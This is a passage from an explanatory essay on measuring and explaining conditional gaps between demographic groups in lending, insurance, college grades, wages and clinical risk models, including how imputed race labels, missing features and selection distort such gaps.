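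A broad category can also make a constant gap look like a regional one. Suppose group B contains two populations, one that repays at the same rate as group A and one that repays at a rate 0.20 lower, whatever their features. The gap between groups A and B would be 0.02 in a region where the lower-repaying population makes up 10% of group B, and 0.18 in a region where it makes up 90%. A search would report the region with the larger gap and define it by a rule about income or tenure, although neither feature changes how either population compares with group A. A label that separates the two populations would correct this, but more data with the same broad label would not.

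### Missing labels

Some people leave questions about race or gender blank, and analysts commonly drop their records. This is harmless within a cell if the blanks are unrelated to the outcome. But suppose half of the group B borrowers who defaulted in the high-income, short-tenure cell didn't state their group. Of the 160 group B borrowers in the cell who did state it, 120 repaid, so the observed repayment rate is 0.75 and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05.

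Many datasets don't record anyone's demographic group. US law requires lenders to record race for mortgages but generally bars them from doing so for other loans. Regulators have therefore inferred borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, most prominently in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013.

The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

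Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that Black people nationally are three times as likely as White people to live in a certain neighbourhood. The method gives someone with that surname who lives there a 75% probability of being Black. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other.

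*STRATA* (2025) reports that the method mislabels 15.1% of voters in Florida and misses 99% of those in the "Other" category. It also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in approval rates by up to 43%.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that the average outcome under each imputed label is a weighted mixture of the true groups' averages. Suppose a method mislabels 20% of each group at random in the original high-income, short-tenure cell:

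| Imputed label | True group A | True group B | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 40 | 0.771 |
| B | 60 | 160 | 0.655 |

The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.117. Random label errors multiply the gap by a factor equal to the share of "A" labels that are correct plus the share of "B" labels that are correct, minus 1. Here that factor is 0.857 + 0.727 − 1 = 0.584.

The effect is much worse when one group is scarce. With 300 borrowers from group A and 3 from group B, about 62 people get the label "B" at the same error rate, and 60 of them belong to group A. The measured gap is 0.007. A sample of 62 also looks adequate, so the lender may not notice that group B is scarce.

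Error rates in group labels can mislead a search if they differ between regions. Suppose two groups of equal size have a true gap of 0.20 everywhere. The measured gap is 0.18 where the method mislabels 5% of each group and 0.08 where it mislabels 30%, so the search would pick out the region with the most accurate labels.

### How wrong labels create a gap

Imputed labels can also produce a gap where none exists. Suppose a region contains 200 borrowers from each group, with half of each group in poor neighbourhoods and half in rich ones. Everyone repays with probability 0.60 in poor neighbourhoods and 0.80 in rich ones, so the overall repayment probability is 0.70 for both groups.

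Nationally, members of group B are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods, so the method tends to label people there "B". It mislabels 40% of group A and 10% of group B in poor neighbourhoods, and 10% of group A and 40% of group B in rich ones. People labelled "A" then repay at a rate of 0.73 and people labelled "B" at 0.67, a false gap of 0.06. Comparing people within the same type of neighbourhood would remove this gap, because people with either label repay at the same rate there.

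Xin and colleagues found both effects in records for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race. They matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White voters'. Mixing the groups through wrong labels would alone have reduced this gap to $1.71. But when the researchers used the imputed labels with the actual premiums, the gap was $3.42.

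The gap grew because the method was more likely to label people as members of the group that dominated their ZIP code, and the remaining errors were still correlated with premiums after the researchers accounted for local racial composition, income, poverty and unemployment. With controls for those three economic measures, age and sex, the gap was $1.74 using reported race and $2.27 using imputed race. This dataset is especially prone to the problem because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, and the imputation also uses location, whereas a repayment record depends less directly on where someone lives.

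The direction of the error also varied by group. Before controls, the imputed labels reduced the measured premium gap for Asian and Hispanic voters, so an analyst can't assume that a gap estimated with imputed race is an underestimate.

The method has high accuracy figures, but its errors aren't balanced. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but it labelled only 65% of all voters who reported being Black correctly. It labelled about 140,000 Black voters as White and 82,000 White voters as Black. Xin and colleagues' proof that balanced errors reduce the variation between groups therefore doesn't apply here.

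Some corrections make a different assumption about the errors. BIRDiE, for example, which Xin and colleagues describe, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded features. Other researchers instead calculate the range of gaps compatible with the imputed labels.

A lender that knew the error rates in a region could reverse the mixing if the errors there were random. In the original cell, dividing the measured gap of 0.117 by 0.584 recovers the true gap of 0.20. With only three borrowers from group B, the divisor is 0.036, so the correction also multiplies the sampling error by 28. The corrected gap would have a standard error of about 1.6, although no gap in repayment rates can exceed 1.

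## How large are these differences in real data?

Five datasets that researchers often use to study fairness seem to contain little outcome shift between demographic groups. Liu and colleagues used Adult (US census records of income), BRFSS (a US health survey), the COMPAS data on defendants, and two newer census tasks, which are to predict who has public health insurance and who earns more than $50,000. They trained an XGBoost model on the largest group by sex and race, such as White men in Adult, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-White women. They then calculated

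relative regret = (error rate of the transferred model / lowest error rate achievable in the smaller group) − 1

For example, if the transferred model misclassifies 22% of the smaller group and the best model of the same type misclassifies 20%, the regret is 10%. The regret was small in all five datasets, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the outcome function is largely the same across these groups.

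They found much larger differences between places. A model of income lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when they moved it from California to Puerto Rico, and a model of public insurance lost about 16 points between Nebraska and Louisiana. They attributed 89% of the first loss and 62% of the second to outcome shift. Outcome shift also accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of 169 pairs of places or years with a loss of more than 8 points.

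### What an error rate can miss

A gap between two groups' probabilities affects the error rate only if the probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50%. In the high-income, short-tenure cell of the loan data, the two groups' repayment rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the prediction for both is "repays". A model trained on group A predicts repayment in every cell, and so does the best possible model for group B. Both misclassify the 34% of group B who default, so the relative regret is zero even though repayment rates differ by 20 points in a cell that contains a fifth of group B.

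The gap would barely show up in squared error. Group B's average squared error would be 0.224 with group A's model and 0.216 with its own, a regret of less than 4%. If group B repaid at a rate of 0.40 in the cell instead of 0.60, the regret in the error rate would rise from zero to 12%.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, one with race as an input and one without. Both are right for 76.75% of patients. But of the Black patients the hospital admitted, the model without race identifies 54% and the model with race only 43%. The published figures imply that the model without race predicts admission for about 23% of all Black patients, and the model with race for about 17%. The model with race misses more admissions of Black patients but raises fewer false alarms,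 so its accuracy for them is almost the same, 78.8% compared with 78.6%.

The result from the five datasets is therefore weak evidence that conditional gaps are small. For public insurance, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity to a model of census data improved predictions for nearly every group. The comparison with places is more informative, because the same measure found large differences between places. But Liu and colleagues chose the pairs of places they highlight to cover a wide range of outcome shifts, including very strong ones.

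### Test scores and college grades

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied whether admission tests predict college grades equally well for different groups. They usually fit a regression of first-year grades on test scores, often with high-school grades included, and check whether one group's actual grades are above or below the prediction. They call such a difference *differential prediction*. It is a conditional gap with test scores and school grades as the features.

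Women typically get better grades than men with the same SAT scores. According to *An investigation of ethnic and gender intercept bias in the SAT's prediction*, the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations. That is about 0.14 grade points if, for example, grade averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a four-point scale. Asian American students often outperform White students with the same scores by a similar amount, while Black and Hispanic students tend to get lower grades than their scores predict.

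Researchers call this intercept bias because the two groups' regression lines differ in height. The average difference doesn't show how the gap varies along the score range. To measure that, an analyst has to let the slopes differ, as in the Johnson–Neyman technique.

There is better evidence that the gap varies between colleges. *Differential prediction generalization in college admissions testing* (2016) compares 257,336 women and 220,433 men across 339 samples of students. Higher Ed Dive reports that the maths section of the SAT predicted grades inaccurately by gender at 16% of the 176 colleges, and for Latino students compared with White students at 19%. If each comparison was tested at the 5% level, chance alone would flag about 5% of colleges, so some of the differences are probably real. The College Board, which owns the SAT, had earlier used the same data to argue that the test predicts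 grades well.

Researchers disagree about what the gaps mean. The regressions may omit relevant features, such as students' study habits and attitudes. Grade averages may also not measure the same thing for everyone. If women choose courses with more generous grading, they will have higher averages than men who perform equally well. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* therefore examines grades in individual courses as well as overall averages. It also corrects for *range restriction*. Colleges have grades only for the students they enrolled, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants.

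Differences between high schools may explain some of the racial gaps. Among students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and entered the City University of New York, test scores and school grades overpredicted the college grades of Black and Hispanic students. But students of different races from the same high school showed no such gap once the analysis accounted for the school's characteristics. The overprediction was instead associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students at the school. An analyst who left out the high school would find a racial gap that mostly reflects differences between schools.

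### The gender wage gap

The *sorted effects* method of Chernozhukov and colleagues shows how a gap varies among people, in four steps:

1. Fit a model of the outcome in which the gap between the groups can depend on the features.
2. Use it to estimate the gap for each person's features.
3. Sort these estimates from lowest to highest and report the percentiles, with a confidence band that covers all of them at once.
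4. Compare the average characteristics of the people with the largest and smallest gaps.

The analysis covered about 32,500 White, non-Hispanic US employees aged 25 to 64 who worked full-time all year. The features were marital status, education, region, occupation, industry and years of potential experience. With interactions between them, the model had 332 coefficients, far too many to interpret one by one.

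The raw gap was 23%, and the average gap between women and men with the same features was still about 20%. These figures are differences in log wages, so the widest gap mentioned earlier, 40%, corresponds to pay about 33% lower. The table compares the tenth of women furthest behind comparable men with the tenth least behind, some of whom are ahead. It comes from the version of the model in which the gap can also vary with unobserved characteristics, but the simpler version gives similar results.

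| Characteristic | Furthest behind | Least behind |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 87% | 28% |
| Never married | 4% | 52% |
| High-school diploma only | 30% | 8% |
| Sales or office job | 42% | 19% |
| Managerial or professional job | 38% | 67% |
| Potential experience | 26 years | 13 years |

All of these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing every characteristic in the analysis at once. The differences in marriage and experience are the clearest. When Chen and colleagues compared the most extreme 5% of women at each end instead of 10%, only the differences in marital status, potential experience and work in the education and health industry were significant or close to significant under the strictest correction.

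The table doesn't define a region. Women who are furthest behind are more likely to be married and more likely to work in sales, but the married women and the women in sales could be largely different people. To find a region, an analyst could fit a shallow tree to the estimated gaps, as with a causal forest.

It is also uncertain which women belong in the extreme tenths. In a simplified version of the model, Chernozhukov and colleagues calculated a set of women that should, with 90% confidence, contain the entire tenth furthest behind. The set included 23% of the women in the sample, and the corresponding set for the other extreme included 19%.

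With so many coefficients, sampling noise would make the estimated gaps vary even if the true gap were the same for everyone. Chernozhukov and colleagues correct for this bias by resampling and report that their intervals work well in simulations based on the wage data. So noise seems unlikely to explain the whole range, but the most extreme percentiles are less certain than the overall pattern.

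The experience variable measures potential experience, which is the number of years since a person would have left school, whether or not they were working. A woman of 50 who spent ten years at home with children has the same potential experience as a man of 50 with equal schooling who never stopped working. Part of the wider gap among experienced, married women could therefore come from a difference in actual experience, which the data don't include.

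### Mortgage denials and loan repayments

Chen and colleagues used the same method to study mortgage denials in Boston in 1990. They estimated an average gap of 5.1 percentage points between Black and White applicants, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 8.1. The applicants with the largest gaps had much weaker applications than those with the smallest. Lenders denied 45% of the tenth with the largest gaps and 9% of the tenth with the smallest. Debt payments took up an average of 39% of income in the first group and 25% in the second. In the first group, 46% had a public record of credit problems, compared with 5% in the second.

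This pattern could arise even if race had the same effect on the odds of denial for everyone. Suppose being Black multiplies the odds by 1.8, whatever the applicant's finances:

| Denial rate for White applicants | Denial rate for Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 16.7% | 6.7 points |
| 40% | 54.5% | 14.5 points |

These gaps cover almost the whole estimated range of 0 to 14 points. Applicants with poor credit have the largest gaps in the table simply because their chance of denial is closer to 50%. The sorted effects still show where race is associated with the most additional denials, but they aren't evidence that lenders gave race more weight in weaker applications. To test that, an analyst would have to let the odds ratio vary with the applicant's finances.

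Denials reflect lenders' decisions, not whether borrowers repay. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analysed repayment of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform issued in 2019. The data included every feature that the platform's risk model used, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that the lender knew more than the researchers. Those features did not include race or gender.

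The first test compared returns on loans to different groups. If a lender estimates risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, these returns should be similar, even if one group defaults more often. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

The platform sought higher returns from riskier borrowers. Its average target returns were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, so its pricing policy can't explain why their loans earned less. The researchers then trained their own model on the platform's features, again without race or gender. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Borrowers with similar records therefore repaid at different rates depending on their group, which is the type of difference the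 loan example describes.

The profit figures show only the average difference between groups, not whether the difference is concentrated among borrowers with particular records. Within each racial group, men's loans earned less than women's. The platform didn't record race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. As in the car-insurance data, errors in these labels could make the gaps look larger or smaller than they are. The data also cover only people who received a loan.

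### Disease risk with and without race

Medical researchers have measured conditional gaps by removing race from models that predict disease. If the model without race is accurate overall but underestimates disease in one group, that group has a higher risk than other people with the same features.

The largest recent example, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used data on 931,186 US women aged 40 to 74 who had regular mammograms. Its model estimates each woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer from features such as age, breast density and family history. Doctors can use it to decide who needs more frequent or additional screening. The table covers women who had mammograms every year. "Flagged" means the model put a woman at intermediate or high risk.

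| Group | Actual cases per 100,000 screens | Cases predicted without race | Flagged with race | Flagged without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 83 | 51 | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Hispanic | 41 | 40 | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| White | 40 | 44 | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| Asian | 30 | 39 | 3.4% | 10.2% |

Black women developed advanced cancer about 60% more often than the model without race predicted. The absolute difference was small, at 32 cases per 100,000 screens, but it considerably affected recommendations because many Black women have a risk close to the threshold. Among Black women who did develop advanced cancer, the model that included race flagged 75.3%, while the model without race flagged 47.5%.

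Flagging more women also produces more false alarms. Adding race flags another 34% of Black women, who account for 28% of the advanced cancers among Black women. This implies about 67 cases per 100,000 screens among the newly flagged women, which is lower than the average for Black women but well above the average of 40 for White women.

The AUC, a common measure of how accurately a model ranks women by risk, barely reflects these differences. It was 0.682 with race in the model and 0.677 without it. The AUC depends mostly on how well the model ranks women within each group, and including race hardly changes that ranking.

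Some racial adjustments don't reflect a real gap. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version gave Black and Hispanic women a 15% to 18% lower chance than White women. Later studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden found no evidence that including race meaningfully improved the predictions. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical features such as chronic high blood pressure and worked equally well.

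Other gaps are much smaller after adjustment. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. But removing race from the model would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the 15-point raw gap is therefore associated with differences in the other features.

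### How many medical decisions change

A gap affects a decision only if it moves someone across a threshold. Coots and colleagues used a diabetes risk of 1.5% as the threshold above which the benefits of screening exceed its costs. Adding race and ethnicity to a model based on age and body mass index left the recommendation unchanged for 97% of Black, 96% of Hispanic, 93% of White and 84% of Asian patients. The model without race underestimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but adding race changed the recommendation about five times as often for Asian patients as for Black patients.

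A wrong decision near the threshold also does little harm on average. Coots and colleagues value detecting a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of screening one person. If screening costs $100 and an Asian patient has a true risk of 2%, the expected benefit of screening is 0.02 × $7,000 = $140, which is $40 more than it costs. If a model estimates the risk at 1% and the patient isn't screened as a result, the patient loses that $40 on average. Adding race and ethnicity to the model was worth about $1.50 per person across the whole population and nearly $8 per Asian patient.

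Prediction errors matter more when there isn't enough screening or treatment for everyone who would benefit. If a clinic can screen only people with a predicted risk above 6%, and the model wrongly puts someone with a true risk of 7% below that threshold, the expected loss is $490 − $100 = $390. In later work on other diseases, Coots and colleagues consider a case where only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk can have statins. Adding race to the model would then give Black patients a net benefit equivalent to treating about 80 more people correctly per 10,000, with no downside. Without such rationing, the gain was at most 17 per 10,000 for any racial group and disease they studied.

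Figures for the whole population can hide large effects on a small group. The later study found that 97% of people would get the same recommendation on preventive drugs for breast cancer whether or not the prediction included race. In the data of Kerlikowske and colleagues, adding race changed the risk category of about 34% of Black women. The studies predict different outcomes and use different thresholds, but their percentages are compatible. Black women had 9% of the annual mammograms, so changing the recommendation for a third of them would affect only 3% of all women.

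### Local and uniform gaps

Wages provide the clearest evidence that the gap varies with the features. The model uses log wages, so a constant percentage gap would give every woman the same estimate. Instead, the estimates range from a large gap favouring men to a small gap favouring women. The gap also varies in dollars, because average wages differ by only about 10% between the women furthest behind and those least behind.

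The evidence for local gaps in college grades is more about particular colleges and high schools than particular ranges of test scores. An analyst searching for regions should therefore include the institution as a feature. A search based on scores alone could find a region that merely contains many students from the same few schools.

In lending and medicine, the results are mostly compatible with a roughly constant ratio between the groups' odds or risks. If the ratio is constant, the absolute gap is largest among people already at high risk, such as mortgage applicants with poor credit. But a model with a single coefficient for race assumes a constant ratio, so it can't provide evidence for one.

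The breast cancer data allow a limited check, because Kerlikowske and colleagues report the results separately by how often women had mammograms. Without race, the model predicted 61% of the actual number of advanced cancers among Black women screened every year (95% interval 53% to 70%) and 74% among those screened every two years (63% to 91%). The gap may be wider among women screened every year, but the intervals overlap, so the data are also compatible with the same ratio in both groups.

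Methods that search for local differences have produced only tentative results in medicine. The heart-disease and COVID-19 regions that DiffSub found still need testing on new patients, and the lupus analysis by Lyu and colleagues identified genes instead of a region.

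## What causes a difference, and what should follow from finding one?

Suppose new data confirm the gap in the loan example, where high-income, short-tenure borrowers repay at a rate of 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B. At least five causes could produce this gap. The lender may have left out a relevant feature, or measured a feature or repayment differently in the two groups. It may have seen repayments only from people it had already selected. Someone may also have treated similar borrowers differently.

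More data of the same kind wouldn't show what caused the difference. In an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that many causal models can fit the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

### A feature that nobody recorded

Suppose borrowers in the cell repay with probability 0.90 if they have savings and 0.50 if they don't, regardless of group. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B have savings, group A repays with probability 0.80 and group B with probability 0.60. Adding savings to the features would remove the conditional gap, but it wouldn't explain why the groups' savings differ.

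The obvious test is to record the feature and estimate the gap again. A lender that can't do this can still calculate how strong the feature would have to be to explain the gap. If a two-level feature has the same effect in both groups, it creates a gap equal to its effect on repayment times the difference between the shares of each group that have it, here 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. A feature that raised repayment by only 0.10 would explain half the gap even if everyone in group A had it and no one in group B did.

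Liu and colleagues suspected that their income model was missing a feature when it lost accuracy after being moved from California to Puerto Rico. The region of the data they had found contained educated professionals, whose work often depends on communication, so they added English proficiency from the census database. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. Adding the same feature made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

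More accurate predictions from including language don't establish that language explains the difference in incomes. If limited English goes with lower incomes in California, a model trained there that includes language will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where most people mainly speak Spanish. Those predictions would be more accurate even if incomes in Puerto Rico were low for some other reason. Similarly, a feature closely tied to a demographic group can make a gap disappear by standing in for the group label.

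### A feature measured differently in each group

Now suppose the lender records personal income for group A but household income for group B, and half of group B's "high-income" borrowers in the cell have low personal incomes. If repayment depends on personal income as it does in group A, those borrowers repay at 0.60 and the rest at 0.80. The lender sees a repayment rate of 0.70 for group B, 0.10 below group A's, although people with the same personal income and tenure repay at the same rate in both groups.

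*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a possible medical case, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history had no predictive value.

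Black participants had more colorectal cancer, but fewer of them reported a family history (5.9%, compared with 8.4% of White participants) and more said they didn't know (7.2%, compared with 4.4%). Zink and colleagues infer that the family history data were less reliable for Black participants. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* reports similar evidence from the medical records of 522,105 primary care patients, in which the availability and completeness of family histories varied by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

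In the model that included race, among people without a known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of White participants. Among people with a known family history, the published coefficients imply a ratio of about 0.78. A search could therefore report "no known family history" as a region where Black people have a higher risk, even though the difference may be partly due to the quality of the records.

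Underreporting alone probably can't explain the whole pattern, though. Suppose family history has the same effect in both groups, but only half of the Black participants with a family history reported it. About 6% of those who reported none would then have one, raising their average risk by less than 5%. The odds ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.66, well above the 95% interval for Black participants (0.72 to 1.29). Some people would also have to report family cancers wrongly, or family history would have to predict less for another reason.

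To find out, researchers could compare a sample of reports from each group with relatives' medical records. A lender could also remeasure income for some borrowers in both groups, using the same procedure for everyone.

### An outcome recorded differently in each group

US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that is meant to identify patients with complex health needs but predicts their medical costs. It doesn't use race as an input. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

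The size of the gap between Black and White patients with the same score depends on which outcome is measured. Their costs the following year were almost the same. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the gap in illness was large. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

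Both results are possible because spending depends on access to care as well as on need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients.

An analyst can detect this problem with a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the first one's flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Laboratory results are also imperfect, because they exist only for patients who get tested. A lender whose staff overlook late payments more often for group A could check its default records against the dates payments arrived.

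### Outcomes seen only for people already selected

A lender usually sees repayments only from applicants it approves. Suppose that in both groups, half the applicants in the cell have savings and would repay at 0.90, and the other half don't and would repay at 0.50, so each group would repay at 0.70 overall. The lender approves every applicant in group B. In group A, it approves everyone with savings but only a third of those without. Three-quarters of group A's borrowers then have savings, so they repay at 0.80 while group B's borrowers repay at 0.70.

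The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the lender's stricter standard for group A. If the lender were stricter with group B instead, group B's borrowers would look more reliable, which could hide a real gap in group A's favor.

Some kinds of selection are harmless. Pfohl and colleagues show that selection based only on the recorded features or the group leaves each group's outcome function unchanged. Selection based on the outcome alone changes the rates, but equal rates stay equal. For example, if the lender lost the records of half the borrowers who repaid, the rates in the original cell would become 0.67 and 0.43, but the odds ratio would stay at 2.67. Selection that depends on both the outcome and the group, however, can create a gap where none existed.

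To test for selection, the lender needs outcomes for people it would normally reject. It could approve a small random sample of applicants with high income and short tenure, or find out how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

### Different treatment of similar people

A lender may treat borrowers differently after approval even if their records were identical at that point. If staff charge group B higher interest or grant it fewer payment extensions, more of its members will default. The lender's records of rates, fees and extensions may show this, but an experiment would provide stronger evidence. The lender could offer extensions at random to borrowers in both groups, then estimate how much the gap in default rates would shrink if both groups received them equally often.

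Kusner and Loftus describe an experiment for detecting whether doctors treat ethnic groups differently. Researchers create two patient profiles that are identical except for the names, which are associated with different ethnic groups. If doctors recommend the same treatment for both, the names aren't a source of bias in those decisions. Such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name.

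Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with Black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The trial shows that a doctor's race can affect the care Black patients receive, but it doesn't separate the effects of trust, communication and bias.

### When the outcome affects the features

In the loan example, income and tenure come before repayment. In medicine the order is often reversed, since a disease causes symptoms that a doctor then records as features. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish two ways groups can differ in this situation. Under *label shift*, the disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both. Under *presentation shift*, the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different symptoms.

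Either can produce the same conditional gap. The table gives an invented example with one disease and one symptom.

| | Group A | Group B, label shift | Group B, presentation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Symptom among sick people | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Symptom among healthy people | 10% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Disease among people with the symptom | 67% | 47% | 47% |

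A clinic that saw only people with the symptom couldn't tell these explanations apart, because 47% of its group B patients would have the disease in either case. A random sample of the whole population would show which one is right. Under label shift, the clinic could use a lower risk estimate for group B. Under presentation shift, it would do better to find out what causes the symptom in healthy members of group B and add a test for that.

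An analyst who knows the causal order can narrow down the possible causes of a difference. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. When they moved it from US to Colombian data, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. They assumed that age and sex affect which conditions people have, and that age, sex and condition all affect the photographs. For each variable, they weighted patients so that its assumed causes matched in the two countries, then tested whether the variable still differed.

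The patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the photographs all differed. A second case, involving intensive-care patients, also had several shifts at once. To adapt the method to demographic groups, an analyst would replace the country with the group attribute. If the assumed causal order is right, the results would show which variables differ directly between the groups, but not which of the five causes is responsible.

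### DiffSub's causal claims

Xu and Vreeken argue that some of the regions their algorithm finds have a causal meaning. For demographic groups, they assume that the group attribute affects the features, and that both affect the outcome. The *controlled direct effect* at x is

CDE(x) = E[Y | do(group A, X=x)] − E[Y | do(group B, X=x)]

The notation do(…) means setting these values by intervention instead of observing them. The effect is therefore how much the average outcome would change if we could switch people's group while holding their features at x. Xu and Vreeken state that in a region with zero covariate dependence, this effect is the same for everyone and equals the raw gap.

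Their statement combines two claims. The first is that the raw gap in the region equals the conditional gap at every x where both groups occur, which follows arithmetically if the outcome doesn't vary with the features within either group. The second is that the conditional gap equals the effect of an intervention, which requires that nothing unrecorded influences both the outcome and either the group or the features. Xu and Vreeken acknowledge that unrecorded influences can undermine a causal interpretation. DiffSub's penalty can't guard against them because it measures dependence only on recorded features.

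For example, suppose half the people in each group are reliable. Reliable people repay at a rate of 0.90 and unreliable people at 0.50, whatever their group or income. Employers pay high wages to every reliable person, to a third of the unreliable people in group A, and to none of the unreliable people in group B. High earners then repay at 0.80 in group A and 0.90 in group B. If income is the only feature, the region "high income" has zero covariate dependence and a gap of −0.10. But switching someone's group while holding their income fixed wouldn't affect repayment.

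Xu and Vreeken also propose using regions to test for *full mediation*, which means that the group affects the outcome only through the recorded features. They prove that under full mediation, no region can have both zero covariate dependence and a gap. The proof has three steps:

1. With zero covariate dependence, each group's outcome distribution at any x in the region is the same as its distribution in the whole region.
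2. Under full mediation, the two groups have the same outcome distribution at any given x.
3. At an x where both groups occur, the two regional distributions must therefore both equal this shared distribution, so they equal each other.

The third step needs overlap. Suppose that among borrowers with long tenure, everyone in group A has a high income and everyone in group B has a low one. Group A repays at a rate of 0.90 and group B at 0.70, so the gap is 0.20. Covariate dependence is zero because the outcome doesn't vary within either group, but there is no outcome shift in the loan data at either income level. Xu and Vreeken assume overlap, but DiffSub's search doesn't check for it at every x.

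With overlap, the proof is valid but limited in what it rules out. It uses only the condition that outcome and group are independent given the recorded features, regardless of the direction of the causal arrows. A gap in a region with zero dependence therefore shows that the recorded features don't account for the whole difference. It doesn't show that the group has a direct effect, as the employer example demonstrates. In real data, the estimated dependence also won't be exactly zero, so a small gap could still come from covariate shift.

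### Can race or gender be a cause?

A more basic objection is that the intervention may not make sense. No one can assign a person's race or gender the way a doctor can assign a drug. It is also unclear what changing someone's race while keeping their schooling, job and neighbourhood the same would mean, since race may have influenced all three. Pfohl and colleagues avoid the problem by not treating group membership as a direct cause. In their causal diagrams, groups differ because unrecorded factors that affect the features or outcomes are distributed differently across groups.

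One reply is that researchers can use well-defined interventions to vary something more specific than group membership. They can change the name on an application, which changes the group that a decision-maker perceives, or randomly assign who treats a patient.

This reply works for decisions, but not for every gap in outcomes. Changing the name on a loan file might affect how staff treat the borrower, but not whether the borrower has savings. It seems more useful to estimate the effect of something the lender could change, such as the interest rate, than to attribute the whole 0.20 to group membership.

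### Correcting the data or the treatment

A more accurate model is sometimes the wrong remedy. If group B defaults more because the lender charges it more, the lender should change the charges. A model that includes the group will predict those defaults and seem to justify the higher charges.

The algorithm that predicted medical costs had a different problem, but adding race would have done little to fix it either, because the cost predictions were already roughly accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% of patients when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

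Singh and colleagues found a measurement problem while investigating why a model that predicts hospital readmissions became less accurate. They had trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Overall accuracy fell by 6.1%, but covariate shift reduced accuracy by 15.4% in a region containing 41.8% of the second hospital's patients.

After the SHIFT test detects a harmful shift, a second stage looks for an explanation. For each feature or set of features, it tests the null hypothesis that a shift involving those features alone accounts for the change in performance, and it flags the features if it can't reject that hypothesis. A flagged feature is therefore only a possible explanation, and a small sample may leave many features flagged.

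In the hospital data, the leading candidate for both covariate shift and outcome shift was the number of emergency visits. This suggested that the feature's definition might have changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the count differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. They report no such change for outcome shift.

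The study compared hospitals, but a similar error could affect demographic groups within one hospital. If the count leaves out visits to other hospitals, it will be too low for whichever group goes elsewhere more often. Obtaining data on the missing visits would correct this without having to add the group attribute to the model.

### Updating or collecting data for one region

Singh and colleagues also moved a model of public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7%. SHIFT found a region with about half of the Louisiana records, where accuracy fell by 19.4%, and flagged the demographic features as a possible explanation. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with updating it only in that region and only with those features. The table gives the AUC as a percentage.

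| Model | Everyone | Where the original model did badly | Where full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
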